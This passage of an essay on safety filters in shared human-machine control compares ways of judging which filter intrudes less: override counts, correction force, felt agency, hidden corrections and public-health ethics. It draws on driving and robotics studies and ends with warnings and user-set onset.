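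The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's ratings, *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), require lane centring to encourage drivers to steer along with it. It should not switch off whenever they move the wheel. Designers of filters that act early have a similar reason to let the filter yield slightly to the driver and stay on, because drivers who have learned to leave the wheel alone will be slower to correct the filter when its forecast is wrong.

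## What should count as intruding less

Two people could agree on every measurement of two safety systems and still disagree about which intrudes less, because they mean different things by intrusion. They might mean any override at all, the force of the corrections, a weaker sense of control, or influence that the person doesn't notice. For example, a pilot may not mind a system that takes over completely once in a career, while a driver may hate one that tugs at the wheel every few minutes.

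### Any override

On the simplest account, a filter intrudes whenever it applies something other than the human command, so fewer and later interventions are better. The best argument for this account is that a filter that waits until the last moment leaves people free to do anything they can still recover from, including things its designers would never do. It also keeps responsibility clear, because the person controlled everything that happened before the filter took over. According to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, people's ability to see themselves as agents plays a key role in assigning moral and legal responsibility.

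One way to measure freedom is to count the options a person has left. Suppose the driver in the wall example can command anything from 2 m/s² of acceleration to 5 m/s² of braking. The filter that brakes at the last moment allows only full braking for two seconds, which removes a range 7 m/s² wide. The filter that brakes early and uniformly spends ten seconds blocking acceleration and any braking weaker than 1 m/s², a range 3 m/s² wide. Multiplying width by time gives 14 for the late filter and 30 for the early one, so the late filter takes away less by this measure.

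Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, argues against merely counting the freedoms a measure removes. He would ask which freedoms they are, because some are worth more than others. Most of what the early filter forbids is coasting or accelerating towards a wall, which few drivers want to do. But it also limits the choice of when to brake, which is much of the sport to a racing driver. To a commuter, that choice may matter about as little as choosing between two equally good washing liquids, Byskov's example of a freedom with little value. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which freedoms matter, and with a safety filter that would usually be the designer.

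The strongest objection to counting overrides is that a light touch on the brake counts as much as a complete takeover.

### Degree or kind

Oh and colleagues make this objection when they call agency a "game of degree" rather than a "game of kind", meaning that it depends on how much the system intervenes, not on whether it intervenes at all. Research on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions, mostly supports them. According to *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, people can feel more or less in control, and this variation is particularly clear with machines.

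In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer a robot arm towards a can with a joystick, while the robot contributed a share of the direction of movement, set at several levels from 0 to 100 per cent. Ratings of control fell as the robot's share rose. Judging by the statistical tests, most of the drop came in the middle of the range, so a small share of help may reduce the sense of control only slightly. Each person rated each level only once, so this pattern is tentative.

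These results are a good reason to treat a nudge and a takeover differently, but it still matters whether a filter intervenes at all. Someone who reads one page of a private diary intrudes less than someone who reads all of it, but both intrude.

Sorting filters into more and less intrusive kinds doesn't work well either. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, discuss a similar distinction between taxes and bans. A tax of a million per cent on sugary drinks would in effect be a ban, and a tax that applied only in the poorest areas might be worse, all things considered, than a ban that applied to everyone. They conclude that particular measures have to be compared. Filters have to be compared individually too. The gradual blending on the X-62 left the pilot with almost no influence at the geofence, although it was supposed to be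 the gentler kind.

The claim about degree also doesn't settle when a filter should act, because it ranks a small correction below a large one without establishing how many small corrections are as bad as one large one. The racing trial tested the claim mainly on beginners. Each group averaged about 2.2 on the researchers' five-point scale of experience, where 2 means ordinary driving and no racing. Professional racers may care more about whether the filter intervenes at all.

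### The force of the corrections

If intrusion comes in degrees, the size of the corrections is an obvious measure. A filter can compute it while running, without asking the person. Collier and colleagues found that people felt less in control when the angle between the arm's movement and their command was larger, and the paper suggests using this angle to monitor the sense of agency in real time. Early, light correction usually counts as less intrusive when measured by peak force or summed squares, but summed sizes can give a tie, as in the wall example.

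The main weakness of this account is that it ignores what the person was trying to do. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021), 19 men drove in a simulator in which another car cut in and suddenly slowed down. In half of the trials, the system began braking a tenth of a second later, about 0.6 seconds before a driver would normally reach the pedal. It braked at 5 m/s², as hard as the last-moment filter in the wall example.

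This was a large intervention when measured by force. Yet the drivers rated their control over the car's speed about as highly with it as without it, at more than 5 on a seven-point scale. The researchers attribute this to the system doing what the drivers already intended to do, only sooner and more smoothly. They chose the sample size to detect a fairly large drop in these ratings, so the experiment could have missed a small one. They also didn't test braking against the driver's wishes, which would probably have felt much worse at the same force.

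### Feeling in control

Perhaps the person's own experience should decide what counts as intruding less. The argument is that intrusion is something people experience, so measurements of force matter only as a guide to what they mind. People will also give up a good deal of convenience to keep control. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were, on average, more satisfied operating a robot by hand than with full automation, although automation took significantly less effort.

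Predictability should count too, because a correction that surprises people can make them feel less in control than a larger one they expected. In the racing trial, drivers rated the last-moment filter significantly less predictable than unassisted drivers rated their supposed assistant. This comparison is odd because the researchers had told everyone they might receive help, so the unassisted drivers were rating an assistant that never acted.

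A more serious problem is that people can feel more in control when a computer ignores some of their commands. In Wen, Yamashita and Asama's *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half of the trials, when the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned it away. This removed about 42 per cent of the students' commands, and only one student noticed, but they reached the square faster and rated their control higher.

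The researchers think people infer control from success when they can't easily match what they did with what happened. When the dot responded within a tenth of a second, the help didn't change the ratings, so the illusion may be weaker with machines that react immediately.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found a similar effect with a joystick. Participants tracked a moving target while the computer secretly reduced their errors. They felt more in control when it removed a third of the error, and in a second experiment the feeling began to decline only when it removed more than 90 per cent. A designer who optimized only for felt control could therefore remove most of a person's real control and still get high ratings.

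### Corrections that nobody notices

The researchers who ran the dot experiment suggest that automation would probably strengthen the sense of agency if it improved performance without the operator's awareness. This should worry anyone who considers hidden influence a form of intrusion, because people can't object to or learn from a correction they haven't noticed. A driver whose car quietly brakes before every corner may conclude that they are judging the corners well. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) similarly warns that when people and machines share control of sensing, a mismatch between what users intend, what the machine does and what users can perceive may undermine users' effective control.

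Whole-trajectory filters are particularly open to this criticism because they can replace one obvious correction with many slight ones. A conscious pilot knows when a last-moment takeover has happened, but most of Collier and colleagues' participants couldn't tell which of two attempts had involved more help when the robot's share differed by 10 percentage points.

People already accept a lot of hidden correction. The simulated car in the racing trial had anti-lock brakes, stability control and traction control switched on, even for the "unassisted" drivers, and the researchers didn't count these systems' effects as corrections. Drivers seem to accept such systems because they broadly know what the systems do and want them to do it. If so, a filter needn't announce every small correction, as long as the person understands beforehand that it will make them.

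### The least restrictive alternative

Public health officials face a similar problem when they restrict people's actions to prevent harm. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, propose five conditions for such a restriction. It should be likely to work, its benefits should outweigh what it infringes, it should be necessary, it should infringe as little as possible, and officials should explain it to the people affected. For example, officials should prefer paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment over detaining them, other things being equal. A filter that nobody has explained would fail the last condition, which supports the objection to hidden influence.

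The "intervention ladder" in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007) ranks policies by how much they intrude. From bottom to top, the rungs are doing nothing, providing information, enabling choices, changing the default, offering incentives or disincentives, restricting choice, and eliminating choice. A last-moment takeover belongs on the top rung, and a filter that forbids only some commands belongs one rung lower. But the last-moment filter spends most of the run on the bottom rung. The ladder provides no way to compare two seconds on the top rung with ten seconds on the one below.

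What counts as intruding less depends on whether we judge each correction separately or the run as a whole. If we judge each one separately, an early correction is never necessary, because the car can still stop if the filter waits a little longer. A filter that corrected only when necessary in this sense would brake fully at the last moment, even if the driver would have preferred ten seconds of light braking.

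Childress and colleagues apply their conditions to policies and programmes, which suggests judging the run as a whole. Allen and Selgelid's argument suggests the same, although neither paper discusses machines. Allen and Selgelid say the principle should be used to choose between measures that achieve the same specific aim equally well. Several measures together may be justified when their aims differ, as when quarantine limits the spread of a disease and medicine helps those who already have it. All the corrections in one run have the same aim, so it makes sense to compare complete plans for stopping the car.

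Judging the whole trajectory doesn't always favour early action, because a filter that acts early also corrects drivers who would have braked unaided. Childress and colleagues prefer selective programmes to universal ones, and voluntary to compulsory ones, whenever these would achieve the goal. For a filter, that means looking for signs that a particular driver needs help before correcting everyone.

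The principle is less useful when the alternatives aren't equally safe. If worn brakes mean that a vehicle with a last-moment filter sometimes hits the wall, a designer has to weigh the extra safety of acting early against the extra intrusion. Ethicists also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Childress and colleagues put it on whoever proposes the more coercive measure. Allen and Selgelid doubt this, because people can die while others wait for proof, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics agrees that doing nothing also needs a justification.

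*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) disputes the intervention ladder's assumption that people have the most autonomy when nobody intervenes. It proposes a two-sided ladder in which an intervention can also increase autonomy. This fits the maze experiment, where people felt that the robot followed them better when the filter was on.

### An expert and a novice

An expert driver might recover unaided 99 times in 100. A last-moment filter would almost never override this driver, and its expected sum of squares would also be lower than with early braking, as in the wall example. Early braking would probably also reduce the expert's sense of control, because an expert who brakes late on purpose doesn't want to slow down at once, unlike the drivers in the cut-in experiment. Hidden corrections would be worse still, because the car would no longer respond as the expert had learned to expect.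 Waiting is therefore better on all four accounts, although the rare correction should still stay as close as possible to the expert's command.

The accounts disagree about a novice who usually fails to recover. The filter will have to intervene at most corners whether it acts early or late, so the number of interventions is about the same. Acting late means less time under correction, but acting early uses less force. Acting early probably also leaves novices feeling more in control, because they want to stay on the track and may take the credit for doing so. But a novice who doesn't notice the help may feel like a good driver without having learned where to brake, and will find out only when the filter is off.

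A filter that treats both drivers alike is wrong for one of them. It could start by correcting late and shift to correcting earlier for a driver who repeatedly needs help, but a novice would receive the harshest corrections while the filter was still learning.

### Warnings, visible corrections and a choice of onset

A warning before any correction avoids much of the conflict because it leaves the command unchanged, makes a later correction less surprising and hides nothing. The ladder ranks information as less intrusive than any restriction. Oh and colleagues propose adding cues to coach the driver before their filter has to act, but they haven't tested this.

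The warning has to leave the driver time to react. In pilot tests for the cut-in experiment, drivers took about 0.7 seconds to press the brake. At 10 metres per second the car covers 7 metres in that time, so a warning 17 metres from the wall leaves just enough room to stop with full braking. A warning at 27 metres would let the driver stop with half the braking force. But it would also sound for an expert who was going to brake at 15 metres anyway, and people switch off systems that bother them needlessly.

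Warnings don't always work. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that information campaigns had limited success with seat belts, and that wearing them became nearly universal only after the law required it. A safety filter can take over if the driver ignores a warning, so a designer can try a warning first without relying on it.

Another remedy is to let people see or feel the filter's corrections. In the racing trial, both filters displayed their corrections as arrows, so the arrows alone can't explain why drivers preferred the barrier filter. Such signals can also mislead. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key, and told them that in most trials it would stop automatically. When the circle flashed in response to the key, people felt more responsible for stopping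 it, although the key had not stopped it. A useful display should therefore show what the filter changed, not just confirm that the person pressed something.

People could also choose when corrections begin, for example by setting γ in the barrier filter from the racing trial. An expert could have them begin late, and a novice early. The choice would still affect safety if the learned boundary were wrong, because starting later leaves less room for error.

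Collier and colleagues' experiment suggests that many people wouldn't use such a setting much. In the second part, participants could turn a dial at any time to change the robot's share of control, which started at 50 per cent. They left the dial alone during two thirds of the 192 trials, and the average setting was at or near the starting value in just over half of the trials. The researchers suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention, and that the starting value influenced people. Setting the onset before a drive would avoid the first problem, but many drivers would probably still keep the designer's default.
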